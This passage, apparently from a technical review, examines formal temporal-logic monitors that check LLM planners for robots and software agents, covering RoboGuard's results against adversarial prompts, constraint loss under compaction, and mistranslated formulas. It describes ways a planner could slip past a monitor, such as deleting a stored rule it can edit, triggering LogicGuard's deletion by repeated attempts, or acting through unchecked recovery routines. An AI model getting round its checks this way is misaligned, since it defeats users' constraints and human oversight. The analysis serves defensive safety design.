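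SELP completed every drone task, yet 4.8% of its plans were unsafe, so running out of time can't explain those failures. SELP chooses its formula by a vote among many translations of the request, and a wrong translation can account for some of the unsafe plans. Wu and colleagues also note that SELP has no feedback mechanism, so the evaluation tested first plans, not revisions after a failed grasp.

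### Agent-C: replacing calls to software tools

Agent-C applies a similar check to agents that use software tools, such as a shop's agent that must send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The system adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses a logic solver to check whether the result complies with the policies. It can also query the shop's database, so the check can cover facts not mentioned in the conversation.

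If a call fails the check, Agent-C discards it and has the language model generate another. With an open model, it can resume from the last acceptable part of the call, but with a closed model it has to request a whole new one. If no attempt passes within the limit, the agent issues a harmless call that only records an error. This avoids the fault in the verifier-tax experiment, where the third rejected action went ahead. Agent-C also distinguishes a safe ending from one that leaves an obligation unmet, such as a file left open, though detecting the obligation doesn't fulfil it.

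Kamath and colleagues tested the system on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the simulation that the verifier-tax study also used. Policy compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The safe success rate, which is the share of tasks completed while complying, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The gains in safe success are small, but they are evidence that enforcement needn't reduce it. They also suggest that the very low scores in the verifier-tax study came mainly from its weak models and unreliable verifier.

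These results may not carry over to robots. A database lookup can confirm that two payment methods match, and a rejected call changes nothing. A robot has to infer from its sensors whether it is holding the phone, and it may be halfway through a movement when it needs an alternative. Generating another command also does not help if the robot is already in a position where every command breaks a rule.

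### RoboGuard: the whole plan or none of it

RoboGuard starts with general rules from the system's designer, such as respecting privacy, not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. A language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes the formulas. If the map shows a construction site, for example, it might write a formula that forbids the robot from going there. This model never receives the user's instructions, so the constraints come from the designer and the map, not the user.

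RoboGuard's Algorithm 1 then decides what to do with the plan:

1. It translates the plan into a formula and then into a sequence of actions that an automaton can read.
2. It builds an automaton from the safety formula.
3. It runs the automaton through the whole sequence.
4. If the last state is accepting, it returns the plan. Otherwise it returns the safety formula.

Ravichandran and colleagues give a short proof that the outcome always complies with the safety formula. Either the automaton has accepted the plan, or the robot acts on the safety formula alone. They complete the proof by appealing to an earlier method for planning under conflicting requirements. The theorem holds only if some behaviour satisfies the formula. If the language model writes two contradictory rules, returning their conjunction gives the robot nothing safe to do.

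The fallback keeps none of the user's plan. Suppose RoboGuard has a formula against picking up the phone, and the planner proposes to switch on the coffee machine, shelve the book, visit the television and then pick up the phone. Only the last step is forbidden, but the algorithm discards all four. The formula doesn't require the other steps, so a robot that stands still satisfies it. A shield that checked one action at a time would have allowed the first three steps and blocked only the last.

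Ravichandran and colleagues simplified an earlier method, which can weigh many requirements by priority, to a choice between two outcomes. Their description of the result as following the proposed plan as far as possible is true only of the earlier method. The planner could still propose a better plan after a rejection, but whether the errand gets done would then depend on the planner again, as it does with re-prompting.

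The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour in indoor and outdoor settings, with GPT-4o both planning and writing the safety formulas. Under the most effective adversarial prompts, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could inspect its workings and adapt to it. In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 100% to zero.

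RoboGuard didn't interfere with any of the safe tasks, and the robot completed all of them both with and without it. These tasks were simple requests, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, and most didn't come close to a forbidden action. The results show that RoboGuard rarely, if ever, rejects harmless plans of this kind, but the tests didn't measure how many useful errands it would abandon because of one bad step.

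The theorem covers the choice between the plan and the formula, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. A further experiment changed only how the language model wrote the formulas. In a simulated office building, the robot carried out 4.3% of unsafe plans when the model reasoned step by step before writing each formula, 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly, and 25.7% when it also sampled its answers more randomly.

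## Carrying constraints from one revision to the next

RoboGuard generates new formulas for each map, so its protection can change from one plan to the next. If the formula stays the same, a monitor catches the prohibitions, orderings and numerical limits that a revision drops, even if the planner no longer retains them. This depends on four assumptions about the system around the planner, and several published systems don't meet all four.

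### Why the planner's memory doesn't matter

The premises are:

1. The system stores the formula outside the planner.
2. Only an authorised person can change the formula.
3. Every action passes the monitor before the robot carries it out.
4. The monitor keeps its state when the planner writes a revision.

At the start of the errand, the automaton has a path to an accepting state. The monitor allows an action only if such a path still exists afterwards, so one exists after every allowed action. This holds across the whole trace, even when the actions come from revised plans that contradict each other, because the monitor applies the same test whichever plan an action comes from.

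The robot therefore never breaks the phone, coffee-machine or hallway rule. The monitor protects the television rule less, because it can't make the visit happen. For the argument to hold, the formula must also match what the user meant, the propositions must be accurate, and actions must have the effects the monitor predicts.

If a constraint exists only in the planner's prompt, revisions can't be checked against it once the prompt has lost it. Long-running agents often replace their history with a summary, a process called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied side constraints, a class of user constraints that these summaries often lose. In records of coding agents at work, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. A constraint was more likely to survive if the user repeated it, stated it late in the conversation or phrased it as a direct, strict order.

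Agents may still follow constraints that a summary drops. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from SWE-chat, 48 of which the summaries had dropped. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the other 24 (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 kept constraints that became relevant again (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The more important finding is that agents often broke constraints that were still in the summary. Better storage alone would not prevent those violations, but a monitor that checks every action could.

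The premise about authority fails if the planner can edit the stored rules, perhaps because a developer gave it a tool for updating them. When the monitor blocks "pick up the phone", the easiest way for the planner to proceed is to delete the phone rule. The monitor will then correctly report that the plan violates none of the remaining rules.

Actions can also bypass the monitor. Suppose the arm has a recovery routine that, after a failed grasp, lifts whatever is lying on the object. The planner proposed only picking up the book, and the monitor checked only that, but the routine picks up the phone lying on it. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the routine's movements too, or its model of "pick up the book" has to include everything the routine might do.

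### The hallway count across a revision

Return to the robot that has entered the hallway twice, drops the book and receives a revision with two more entries. With HALLₙ as the formula that remains when the robot has *n* entries left, the result of checking the revision depends on where the monitor starts:

| Point in the revised plan | Monitor that kept its state | Monitor that restarted with the revision |
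|---|---|---|
| before the first action | HALL₁ | HALL₃ |
| after the first entry | HALL₀ | HALL₂ |
| after the second entry | *false* | HALL₁ |

The restarted monitor accepts the plan because it counts one entry fewer than the limit, although the robot would enter the hallway four times during the errand. The monitor that kept its state rejects the plan before the robot moves or, if it checks only one action at a time, blocks the fourth entry.

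Restarting the monitor doesn't affect the phone rule as long as the robot hasn't touched the phone, because that rule's automaton is still in its starting state. If the robot has just shelved the book, a restart erases the requirement that it still visit the television, so the planner can declare the errand finished without that visit. A restart can also cause a false alarm under the coffee-machine rule. Suppose the robot switched the machine on and took the book, and the machine then switched itself off. The restarted monitor detects that the robot is holding the book but has no record that the machine was ever on, so it reports a violation.

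Because revisions usually follow failures, the saved state also has to reflect what the robot did, which may differ from what the plan predicted. If the robot presses the switch and the machine doesn't start, a monitor that relies on the prediction will permanently mark the coffee rule as satisfied, and the revision can then send the robot straight to the book. After a failed action, the monitor should return to its last confirmed state and continue from the propositions the sensors report.

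The saved state can also help the robot choose what to do next. The controller in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) tracks the automaton's state throughout a task and ranks candidate movements by how much progress they would probably make from that state.

### Which losses the monitor catches

The table assumes that all four premises hold at first, and that the monitor has the original formulas for the book errand.

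| What happens to the constraint | Example | Does the monitor catch it? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revision drops a prohibition | It moves the phone to a chair | Yes | Before the robot starts, if the monitor checks the whole plan; otherwise just before the robot picks up the phone |
| The revision drops an ordering | It takes the book before switching on the coffee machine | Yes | Before the robot starts, or just before it takes the book |
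| The revision drops an eventual obligation | It leaves out the television | Only if the errand has an end | When the check reaches the end of the plan, or when the planner declares the errand finished |
| The planner raises a numerical limit | It assumes that five hallway entries are allowed | Yes | Before the robot starts, or just before the fourth entry |
| A language model regenerates the formula in a weaker form | The new formula allows the phone once the book is on the shelf | No | Only a comparison with the old formula can reveal it |
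| The user states a constraint during the errand, but nobody enters it | "Stay out of the bedroom" | No | Never |

If the planner raises the hallway limit in its own text, the monitor still applies the original limit of three. Regenerating the formula is more dangerous because it changes the monitor itself. In AdaPlanBench, planners repeatedly broke constraints that had been disclosed to them. A monitor could catch these violations if someone had first turned each dislike into a formula.

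If the planner writes complete plans, checking each revised plan through to its last step can reveal a missing visit to the television before the robot has used up its permitted entries to the hallway.

A constraint that the user states during the errand has to reach the monitor. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes using a small language model to read each user message and add any constraints to a separate registry. This method preserved many more constraints and could serve as a first stage, but a person or program would still have to turn each entry into a formula. The controller in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* accepts some late constraints directly, such as a region to avoid. It scores how well a movement satisfies the constraint and adjusts the movement accordingly.

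### Testing whether a new formula is weaker

A monitor can't assess a replacement formula, because it only checks traces against the formula it has. But a program can compare the two formulas before the system installs the new one. Call them *old* and *new*. The test is whether any trace satisfies

*new* ∧ ¬*old*

If such a trace exists, the new formula permits something the old one forbade. To check, the program builds an automaton for the combined formula and searches for a path from the starting state to an accepting state. The program can also use the path as an example to show the user.

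Take the weakened phone rule from earlier, in which ¬`holds_phone` W `shelves_book` replaces G ¬`holds_phone`. The test looks for a trace that satisfies

(¬`holds_phone` W `shelves_book`) ∧ F `holds_phone`

A three-step trace is enough. No proposition is true in the first step, the robot shelves the book in the second, and it holds the phone in the third. The system can report to the user that the new rule would let the robot pick up the phone after shelving the book.

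Swapping the formulas shows whether the new one is also stricter in some way. In this example no trace satisfies *old* ∧ ¬*new*, because a robot that never holds the phone certainly doesn't hold it before shelving the book. The two tests together have four possible outcomes:

| Does a trace satisfy *new* ∧ ¬*old*? | Does a trace satisfy *old* ∧ ¬*new*? | How the new formula compares |
|---|---|---|
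| No | No | It has the same meaning |
| Yes | No | It is weaker in every respect in which it differs |
| No | Yes | It is stricter |
| Yes | Yes | It is looser in one respect and stricter in another |

Both tests can find a trace when the television rule is revised. A language model could plausibly regenerate the original, G(`shelves_book` → F `at_tv`), as F `at_tv`, "visit the television at some point". The new formula accepts a robot that visits the television, then shelves the book and stops, which the old one forbids. The old formula accepts a robot that does nothing, because that robot never shelves the book, while the new one requires a visit even then. Neither formula is weaker overall, but the new one permits behaviour that the user had ruled out, so the user should have to approve the change.

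Dantas and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between two candidate translations of the same sentence, with any difference sent back to the language model for correction. They note that nobody has studied the full procedure. A difference between an old rule and its replacement should go to the user instead, since only the user knows whether the change was intended.

The test works only if both formulas use the same propositions. If the new formula uses `phone_in_hand` where the old one has `holds_phone`, the program treats the names as unrelated and finds differences everywhere, unless someone adds the fact that they always have the same value. The test can also find physically impossible traces, such as one in which the robot is in the hallway and at the television at once. Adding facts about the building to the formula rules these out. A more serious problem is that the test misses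 changes in grounding when the formula stays the same. For example, it finds nothing if an update to the vision system means that `holds_phone` no longer covers phones in cases.

The current state is all the monitor needs from the past while its formulas stay the same, but a replacement formula introduced during an errand may depend on events that the old state didn't record. The system therefore has to keep the whole trace and run the new automaton over it. Suppose the user reduces the hallway limit to one after the robot has already entered twice. Replaying the trace then produces a violation immediately, and the system has to ask the user whether the new limit should count only entries from now on. If the new rule needs a proposition that didn't exist earlier, such as `in_bedroom`, the trace can't show whether the robot has already broken it.

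### Who may change a constraint

A user who forbade the robot to touch the phone may later allow it to move the phone. The planner may also infer, without asking, that the user wouldn't mind. Either case can produce the same sentence in a revised plan, "the phone restriction no longer applies", so the system can't tell from the plan alone whether the user lifted the restriction.

The monitor can distinguish a relaxation the user wants from one the planner introduced by checking where the change came from. A relaxation should come from the user's own input, such as a message in an app, not from the planner's account of what the user said. The system can then translate the request into a formula, test whether it is weaker than the current one, show the user what the robot would newly be allowed to do, and install the formula only after the user confirms. The planner may request a change, but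 the request should have no effect until the user agrees.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users confirm the rules for everyday planning problems, such as cooking for a dinner party or scheduling a week. GPT-4 writes the plan and uses templates to translate the rules in the user's request into LTL. The system translates each formula back into English, and a model checker tests the plan against only the rules that the user ticks. If the plan fails, GPT-4 receives the list of broken rules and tries again, for up to three plans in all. Every revision must satisfy the rules the user confirmed, unless the user changes how strictly they apply.

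The user's confirmation is reliable only if the English translation matches the formulas. One of VeriPlan's templates covers the rule that playtime follows picking the children up from school, but its formulas don't specify which comes first. If the English version simply repeats the user's sentence, the user will confirm it without noticing that the order is missing.

In VeriPlan, users relax a rule by moving a slider. At full strictness, the checker rejects every plan that breaks the rule. Below that, it checks the plan against a random sample of the rules, and softer rules are less likely to be in the sample, so a plan can break a softened rule undetected. Four of the twelve people who tried VeriPlan were unsure what the percentages did. For a robot, it would be clearer to let the user replace "never enter the hallway more than three times" with a limit of four, which the monitor can enforce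 every time.

In Lee and colleagues' running example, a counsellor has to bring three relatives to a therapy room. Hospital protocol requires the counsellor to escort them one at a time, and one relative can't be left alone with either of the others. After several failed plans, the user sets the one-at-a-time rule to 50%, reasoning that the counsellor might take two people at once. But that rule comes from the hospital, so the user may have no authority to relax it.

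Relaxing the constraint was also unnecessary. The problem is a version of the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The counsellor can take the difficult relative first, return for the second, bring the difficult one back, take the third across and fetch the difficult one last. This keeps every rule and takes seven walks. VeriPlan asks the user to adjust the constraints or their strictness after three failed plans, but three failures by a language model are weak evidence that no solution exists. Before asking anyone to give up a constraint, a system should first run an ordinary search for a valid plan, which is easy for a problem this small.

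The twelve participants each tried two of three scenarios, with and without parts of the system. They rated the full version as performing better and being more useful and satisfying than a language model alone. These ratings don't measure how many broken rules it caught. Without the rule translator, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it. VeriPlan translates the rules from scratch in each new interaction, and three participants asked for it to remember them. Each new translation could be weaker than the one the user had confirmed, so the weakening test would be useful.

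### Rules that a language model adds and deletes

In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) gave a language model much more authority over the rules. One model plans, and a second, called the critic, reviews completed attempts and adds or removes LTL rules. Most rules have the form "whenever this is true, the next action must not be that". In Minecraft, for example, one rule stops the planner from crafting a second wooden pickaxe while it still has one. A verifier enforces the current rules by re-prompting the planner.

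On 100 simulated household tasks, the critic's rules raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, where the planner had to mine a diamond, they cut the share of failed actions from 23% to 4.5%. A planner based on SayCan reached the diamond in all five runs with the rules and in none of five without them.

Extra attempts may partly explain the household result. The critic worked only on failed tasks, for up to two rounds, which gave the planner further chances that the baseline apparently didn't get. But the low randomness setting makes it less likely that retrying alone would have helped much. Together, the results are good evidence that rules stored outside the planner can stop it from repeating earlier mistakes.

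The experiments don't show how a user's constraints would fare, because they used only rules from the critic. LogicGuard deletes a rule once the planner has run into it more than a fixed number of times, so that a bad rule can't block progress forever. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes but would be dangerous for a user's constraint. The planner could remove the phone rule, for example, by proposing the forbidden action often enough.

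Gokhale and colleagues distinguish safety constraints written by experts from rules that the critic has learned. When the learned rules leave no possible action, the system falls back on a minimal set of handwritten ones. User constraints need to be kept separate from the critic's rules in the same way. A critic could add and delete its own rules, but it should never be able to delete the user's. An added rule can still conflict with a user's constraint. Once the book is on the shelf, for example, a rule that keeps the robot away from the television would make the user's television rule impossible to satisfy. In such a conflict, the system should drop the critic's rule.

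### Revisions that already satisfy the constraints

A monitor can reject a bad revision, but it would be better if the planner produced only good ones. Dantas and colleagues call this verified re-planning and list it among ten open problems. Of the enforcement systems in their survey, Agent-C replaces single calls. The others respond to a violation by blocking the action, recording the violation and continuing, or abandoning the task. None of these systems generates a new section of the plan that satisfies all the constraints and continues towards the goal. Dantas and colleagues classify VeriPlan separately because it helps people revise plans and doesn't re-plan for an agent that is already acting.

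The survey's claim that no current system does this goes further than its evidence. Its 38 studies leave out Safety Chip, RoboGuard and SELP, and a later check found that its screening had missed eleven other relevant papers. SELP comes close to what the survey describes, although Wu and colleagues tested it only on first plans. In principle, SELP could revise a plan by starting from the monitor's saved state instead of the beginning of the automaton. The revised plan would then satisfy the formula over the whole errand, though SELP would still lack a map of the flat.

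Dantas and colleagues propose two approaches. The first is plan repair, which changes a failed plan as little as possible until it passes the check. Its main difficulty is that it works on formal plans, so a system would have to translate the language model's plan into a formal one and back. The second is to constrain the language model while it writes, as Agent-C does for single calls.

No published experiment appears to measure how many dropped or weakened constraints a formal monitor catches over a series of revisions, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a fast-moving field. The closest experiment is in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026). In its system, a language model decides which propositions are true, and formula progression works out whether the resulting sequence breaks a rule. The system detected violations better than language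 models that judged the whole record themselves. Even with small models, it matched or beat the largest models acting as judges.

The judges were less accurate when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more constraints and propositions. Revisions are likely to cause such judges the same difficulty, because the robot may have switched on the coffee machine three plans before it takes the book. But Alamdari and colleagues measured how well the methods detect violations in general. They did not measure what happens to a constraint when a planner repeatedly revises its plan.

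A direct experiment would compare a monitor that keeps its state across revisions with one that restarts at every revision. It would make the robot fail at chosen points, so that the planner had to revise several times under the same constraints. Independent observers would have to decide what counted as a violation, without relying on the monitor's own propositions. The experiment should also count false alarms and tasks completed safely.

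## Constraints translated into the wrong formula

A constraint is mistranslated when its formula means something different from what the user meant. Because the monitor keeps its formulas through every revision, it also keeps the mistake and holds every plan to the wrong rule. Using a better language model to write the plans does not correct the error, because the formula is stored outside the planner.

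Yang and colleagues illustrate translation with the sentence "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". Their diagram sensibly matches the fish with the salmon in the kitchen, but it matches the fridge with the freezer. This may be a slip in the drawing and not something Safety Chip produced, but suppose a monitor used the formula. If the planner put the salmon in the fridge and reached for the pie, as the user wanted, the monitor would reject the action because the salmon wasn't in the freezer. After re-prompting, the planner would replace its correct plan with a wrong one, moving the salmon to the freezer before taking the pie. A planner that responds well to feedback is more likely to make this mistake than one that ignores it.

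The error message may not reveal the mistranslation, because Safety Chip bases the message on the English constraints. The message can quote the user's correct sentence as the reason for an incorrect rejection.

A formula that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because it doesn't cause rejections that might alert somebody. If the translator had matched "pie" with a cake, the robot could take the pie first and the monitor would report nothing. Safety Chip's unchecked formulas probably included both kinds of error.

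### From a sentence to a formula

Safety Chip adapts its translation method from Lang2LTL, a system for robot navigation that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, tested on maps of 21 cities. Take the command "go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank":

1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to things, here "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
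2. The system compares each phrase with the entries in a database of landmarks and chooses the closest match. The store becomes `walmart` and the bank becomes `chase`.
3. The system replaces the phrases with letters, which leaves "go to A, but only after visiting B". Another language model translates this pattern into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
4. The system puts the propositions back in place of the letters, which gives F `walmart` ∧ (¬`walmart` U `chase`).

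The model in step 3 only has to learn sentence patterns with at most five letters and ten operators, so it doesn't need retraining for a new city or flat.

Step 1 can lose part of a phrase. One test command told the robot to end up at the entrance of a Wells Fargo bank, and the model returned only "Wells Fargo". If the same thing happened to "never block the entrance of the kitchen", the robot would have to stay out of the kitchen altogether.

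In step 2, a phrase can match several entries equally well. If the map has two branches of Starbucks with the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random. The user who said "stay away from Starbucks" may have meant the other one, or both.

Step 3 can reverse the order of two events. The prompt that teaches Safety Chip to translate pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula of the form ¬`holds_A` W `at_B`, which forbids picking up A until the robot has been to B. A robot that goes to B without A satisfies this formula, and one that picks up A first, as the user asked, violates it. The next example in the prompt, "pick up A before going to B", has the same meaning but the correct formula, so the prompt gives the language model two contradictory examples.

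Step 4 is a mechanical substitution, but it can turn an earlier mismatch into a formula that rules nothing out. Suppose the user says "don't go to the desk by the window before the desk by the door", and step 2 matches both phrases with the same proposition, `at_desk`. Step 4 then produces ¬`at_desk` W `at_desk`. Every possible trace satisfies this formula, because the robot is never at the desk before the first time it is at the desk. The monitor still checks the formula, but it accepts plans that visit the two desks in the wrong order.

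Lang2LTL found the phrases with 98.01% accuracy and matched them with 98.20% accuracy, but only 81.83% of its complete formulas were right. If the errors were independent and all the percentages referred to whole commands, step 3 would have been right about 85% of the time and would have caused most of the errors.

### Before, unless, after

Many mistakes in step 3 involve small words that people use without thinking. For the pie and the fish, the translator has to choose between U and W, and only U requires the fish to reach the fridge eventually.

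| What the robot does | ¬`holds_pie` U `fish_in_fridge` | ¬`holds_pie` W `fish_in_fridge` |
|---|---|---|
| puts the fish in the fridge, then picks up the pie | satisfied | satisfied |
| picks up the pie while the fish is on the counter | violated | violated |
| brings the newspaper and stops, with the fish still on the counter | violated | satisfied |

The formulas differ only on the last trace, in which both propositions are false at every step. The user's sentence is a prohibition, so W is almost certainly right. With U, the planner can't declare the newspaper errand finished until it has dealt with the fish, and if there is no fish in the house, it can never finish. Yang and colleagues use U in their diagram, but they use W for a similar sentence in the book errand, "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf".

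U does no harm in the example about the store and the bank. That formula also contains F A, so the robot must eventually reach the store, and it can't do so without visiting the bank first. ¬A U B and ¬A W B are equivalent when F A holds. A system that has learned mostly from commands with a destination could therefore use U everywhere without being marked wrong. This would cause problems only when a user forbids A before B without also requiring A.

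"Unless" has at least two readings. Liu and colleagues use W to translate a sentence that forbids leaving a supermarket unless the robot sees a museum, so a single sighting lifts the restriction for good. That reading is too weak for "don't enter the bedroom unless the light is on". Once somebody has switched the light on, ¬`in_bedroom` W `light_on` lets the robot enter even after the light is off again. The user probably meant G(`in_bedroom` → `light_on`), which requires the light to be on at every step the robot is in the room.

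For "after", Lang2LTL distinguishes a delayed reaction, G(a → F b), from a prompt one, G(a → X b), where X means "at the next step". The prompt pattern is for sentences with "immediately after". But what counts as the next step depends on how the system divides time. In Safety Chip's record of the book errand, a single walk from the bookshelf to the bedside table added six steps to the trace, because the robot passed the lamp and the hallway on the way. A user who says "go to the bedside table immediately after the bookshelf" would accept that walk, but it violates the formula with X, because at the next step the robot has left the bookshelf and has not yet reached another named place.

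Sentences can also leave the scope of a condition open, meaning how much of the sentence it governs. "If you shelve the book, go to the television later and never pick up the phone" could become either of these:

- G(`shelves_book` → F `at_tv`) ∧ G ¬`holds_phone`
- G(`shelves_book` → (F `at_tv` ∧ G ¬`holds_phone`))

A robot that picks up the phone, puts it back and then shelves the book violates the upper formula. It can still satisfy the lower one, which bans the phone only once the book is on the shelf. Grammar alone doesn't settle which formula the user meant.

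### How often translations are right

A formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing, so tests of translation need to measure syntax and meaning separately. *LTLGuard* (2026), a translation system for small language models, counts a formula as correct in meaning if it is logically equivalent to the expected one, even if the two are written differently. Its best results for meaning tended to come from combining a grammar that blocks invalid formulas with examples similar to the sentence being translated.

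The two measures can differ greatly. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested a purpose-built translator and several older systems on sentences whose phrases had to match a particular setting. It gave each general-purpose model five worked examples.

| Translator | Valid formulas (%) | Correct meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 14.7 |
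| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.6 | 12.9 |
| NL2TL | 58.7 | 6.8 |
| Lang2LTL | 41.2 | 2.1 |

NeuroNL2LTL also checked automatically whether each formula was satisfiable and non-trivial. Such a check would catch the empty formula about the two desks. But 86.2% of the formulas passed every check while only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong.

The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024, and current ones probably do better, though we can't tell from these results by how much. The scores also depend heavily on the test. Lang2LTL got 2.1% here and 81.83% in the test its developers designed, and neither figure is a good estimate for a household robot.

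*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the difference to finding the phrases and matching them with propositions. When the phrases were already replaced by letters, NL2TL translated 100% of the patterns in the paper's new test sets correctly. When the system also had to find and match the phrases, the best accuracy fell to between 46.2% and 60.1%, depending on the setting, and two other systems scored between 26.2% and 38.4%. The strongest language model in these tests was GPT-4.1-mini.

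This seems to contradict Lang2LTL, which matched phrases almost perfectly and had more trouble with patterns. Most of the difference comes from how the phrases were worded. GPT-4 wrote Lang2LTL's test phrases by paraphrasing the database entries, so they usually kept a name or a street. English and colleagues used looser descriptions. Their warehouse robot had to match "the long chair" to `bench` and "the glass for alcoholic beverage" to `wine_glass`. People at home are likely to describe things loosely too.

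Even the 46.2% score for the warehouse is probably too high. Eight of the nine overall scores that English and colleagues report are identical to their scores on another measure, the share of formulas that correctly classified two example traces, one that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it. A wrong formula can pass that test. In the warehouse, the best method matched every phrase in a sentence only 13.0% of the time, so most of the formulas that passed probably contained at least one wrong proposition.

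The survey by Dantas and colleagues concludes that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, citing rates of 24.8% to 34.2% for semantically correct translations. The lower figure matches *Planetarium* (2024), in which GPT-4o produced valid descriptions 94.4% of the time and correct ones 24.8% of the time. *Planetarium*'s conclusion has no figure matching the 34.2%. *Planetarium* tested translation into the planning language PDDL, not LTL. Its problems involved tasks such as stacking blocks, moving objects with a gripper and painting floor tiles, described in a basic version of PDDL that leaves out time. The survey's conclusion may well be right, but these percentages don't directly measure how often a system would mistranslate a constraint such as the coffee-machine rule.

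### Ten constraints at once

A user with ten constraints needs ten correct formulas. If each formula has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At Lang2LTL's accuracy of 81.83%, it is 13%. For a 95% chance that all ten are correct, the translator would have to get each constraint right 99.5% of the time.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a translator that misreads "before" in one sentence will tend to misread it in the next. Without assuming independence, the probability that all ten translations are right can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors occur together, to 95%, if errors always occur together. Correlated errors make it more likely that all ten are right, but when one is wrong, others tend to be wrong too.

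If a system translates the constraints again for every revision, ten constraints and five plans require fifty translations, and the probability that all of them are correct falls to about 8%, again assuming that errors are independent. A system that translates the constraints once and stores the results makes only ten translations, and people have a fixed set of formulas to check.

### How people read temporal logic

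Checking requires someone who understands the formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a robot-planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

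| Group | Wrong when reading formulas (%) | Wrong when writing formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24 | 47 |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. Without it, the television rule becomes `shelves_book` → F `at_tv`, which applies only if the robot shelves a book at step 0. The robot hasn't shelved anything by then, so the formula holds however often the robot later breaks the intended rule. Four researchers made a different mistake with a sentence about a light that is on in exactly one state. Their formulas required the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, which allows it to be on any number of times before that. The same pattern would mistranslate "enter the hallway exactly once" by allowing earlier entries.

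When reading formulas, students most often mistook U (until) for W (weak until). Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 made this mistake, as did two researchers.

These error rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in practice. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many misconceptions in an earlier round, and participants were not supposed to test their answers with software. However, the formulas were shorter than those in a monitor for ten constraints.

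### Confirming a formula

SELP tries to avoid needing a human reader by voting. It has a language model translate the request several times, groups the formulas that are logically equivalent and keeps the largest group. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that is right more than half the time can reach high confidence this way. If the attempts are independent and each is 60% likely to be right, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 attempts and about 98% with 101. The largest group can be right even when fewer than half of the attempts are, provided the wrong formulas differ from one another.

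But one model's repeated attempts at the same sentence aren't independent in the way this reasoning requires. An average accuracy of 60% could mean that the model gets 60% of sentences right every time and the rest wrong every time, and then voting would change nothing. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it makes a mistake more likely if the model already makes it in most attempts. For example, if the model chooses U for the pie sentence in 80% of its attempts, a vote among eleven chooses U about 99% of the time. The experiments with and without SELP's constrained decoding measure the benefit of enforcing the chosen formula, so they don't show how much voting helps.

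Translating the formula back into English lets a user without training in logic check it. This works best if the program that writes the English doesn't have access to the user's original sentence, since it may otherwise repeat that sentence, as could happen in VeriPlan. The translation also has to make the meaning of the operators clear. A literal version of ¬`holds_pie` U `fish_in_fridge`, "don't hold the pie until the fish is in the fridge", sounds like what the user asked for, but it doesn't make clear that the formula also requires the fish to end up in the fridge. A clearer translation is "The robot must put the fish in the fridge, and must not pick up the pie before then."

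A system can avoid the wording problem by showing the user example traces and asking which are acceptable. English and colleagues suggest feeding such traces back to the translator so it can correct itself. For the pie sentence, the obvious examples are a trace where the fish is put away first and one where the robot takes the pie first, but U and W give the same verdict on each. The system needs the third trace, with the newspaper. It can find this trace by running the test for weakened constraints on the two candidate formulas, then ask the user, "May the robot stop here, with the fish still on the counter?" This helps only if the correct formula is among the candidates, and a user with ten constraints may have to answer many questions.

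Statistical calibration can reduce the number of questions by limiting them to doubtful cases. English and colleagues describe ConformalNL2LTL, a 2025 system that builds a formula piece by piece and asks a human for help when its confidence in a piece falls below a threshold chosen by the user. It relies on conformal prediction, a method that uses examples with known answers to work out how much confidence is enough for a chosen success rate. The guarantee holds on average over commands like those in the examples, not for any particular sentence, and it may fail for a family that talks differently from the people who wrote the examples. Even with a 95% guarantee for each constraint, the chance of translating ten constraints correctly would be only about 60% if errors were independent.

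Yang and colleagues had experts in LTL verify every formula, and they cite a study by Greenman and colleagues as evidence that verifying a formula is easier than writing one. That study supports the claim only indirectly, because its participants translated formulas into English without a sentence to compare them with. A reviewer already knows what the formula is supposed to mean and may read that meaning into it.

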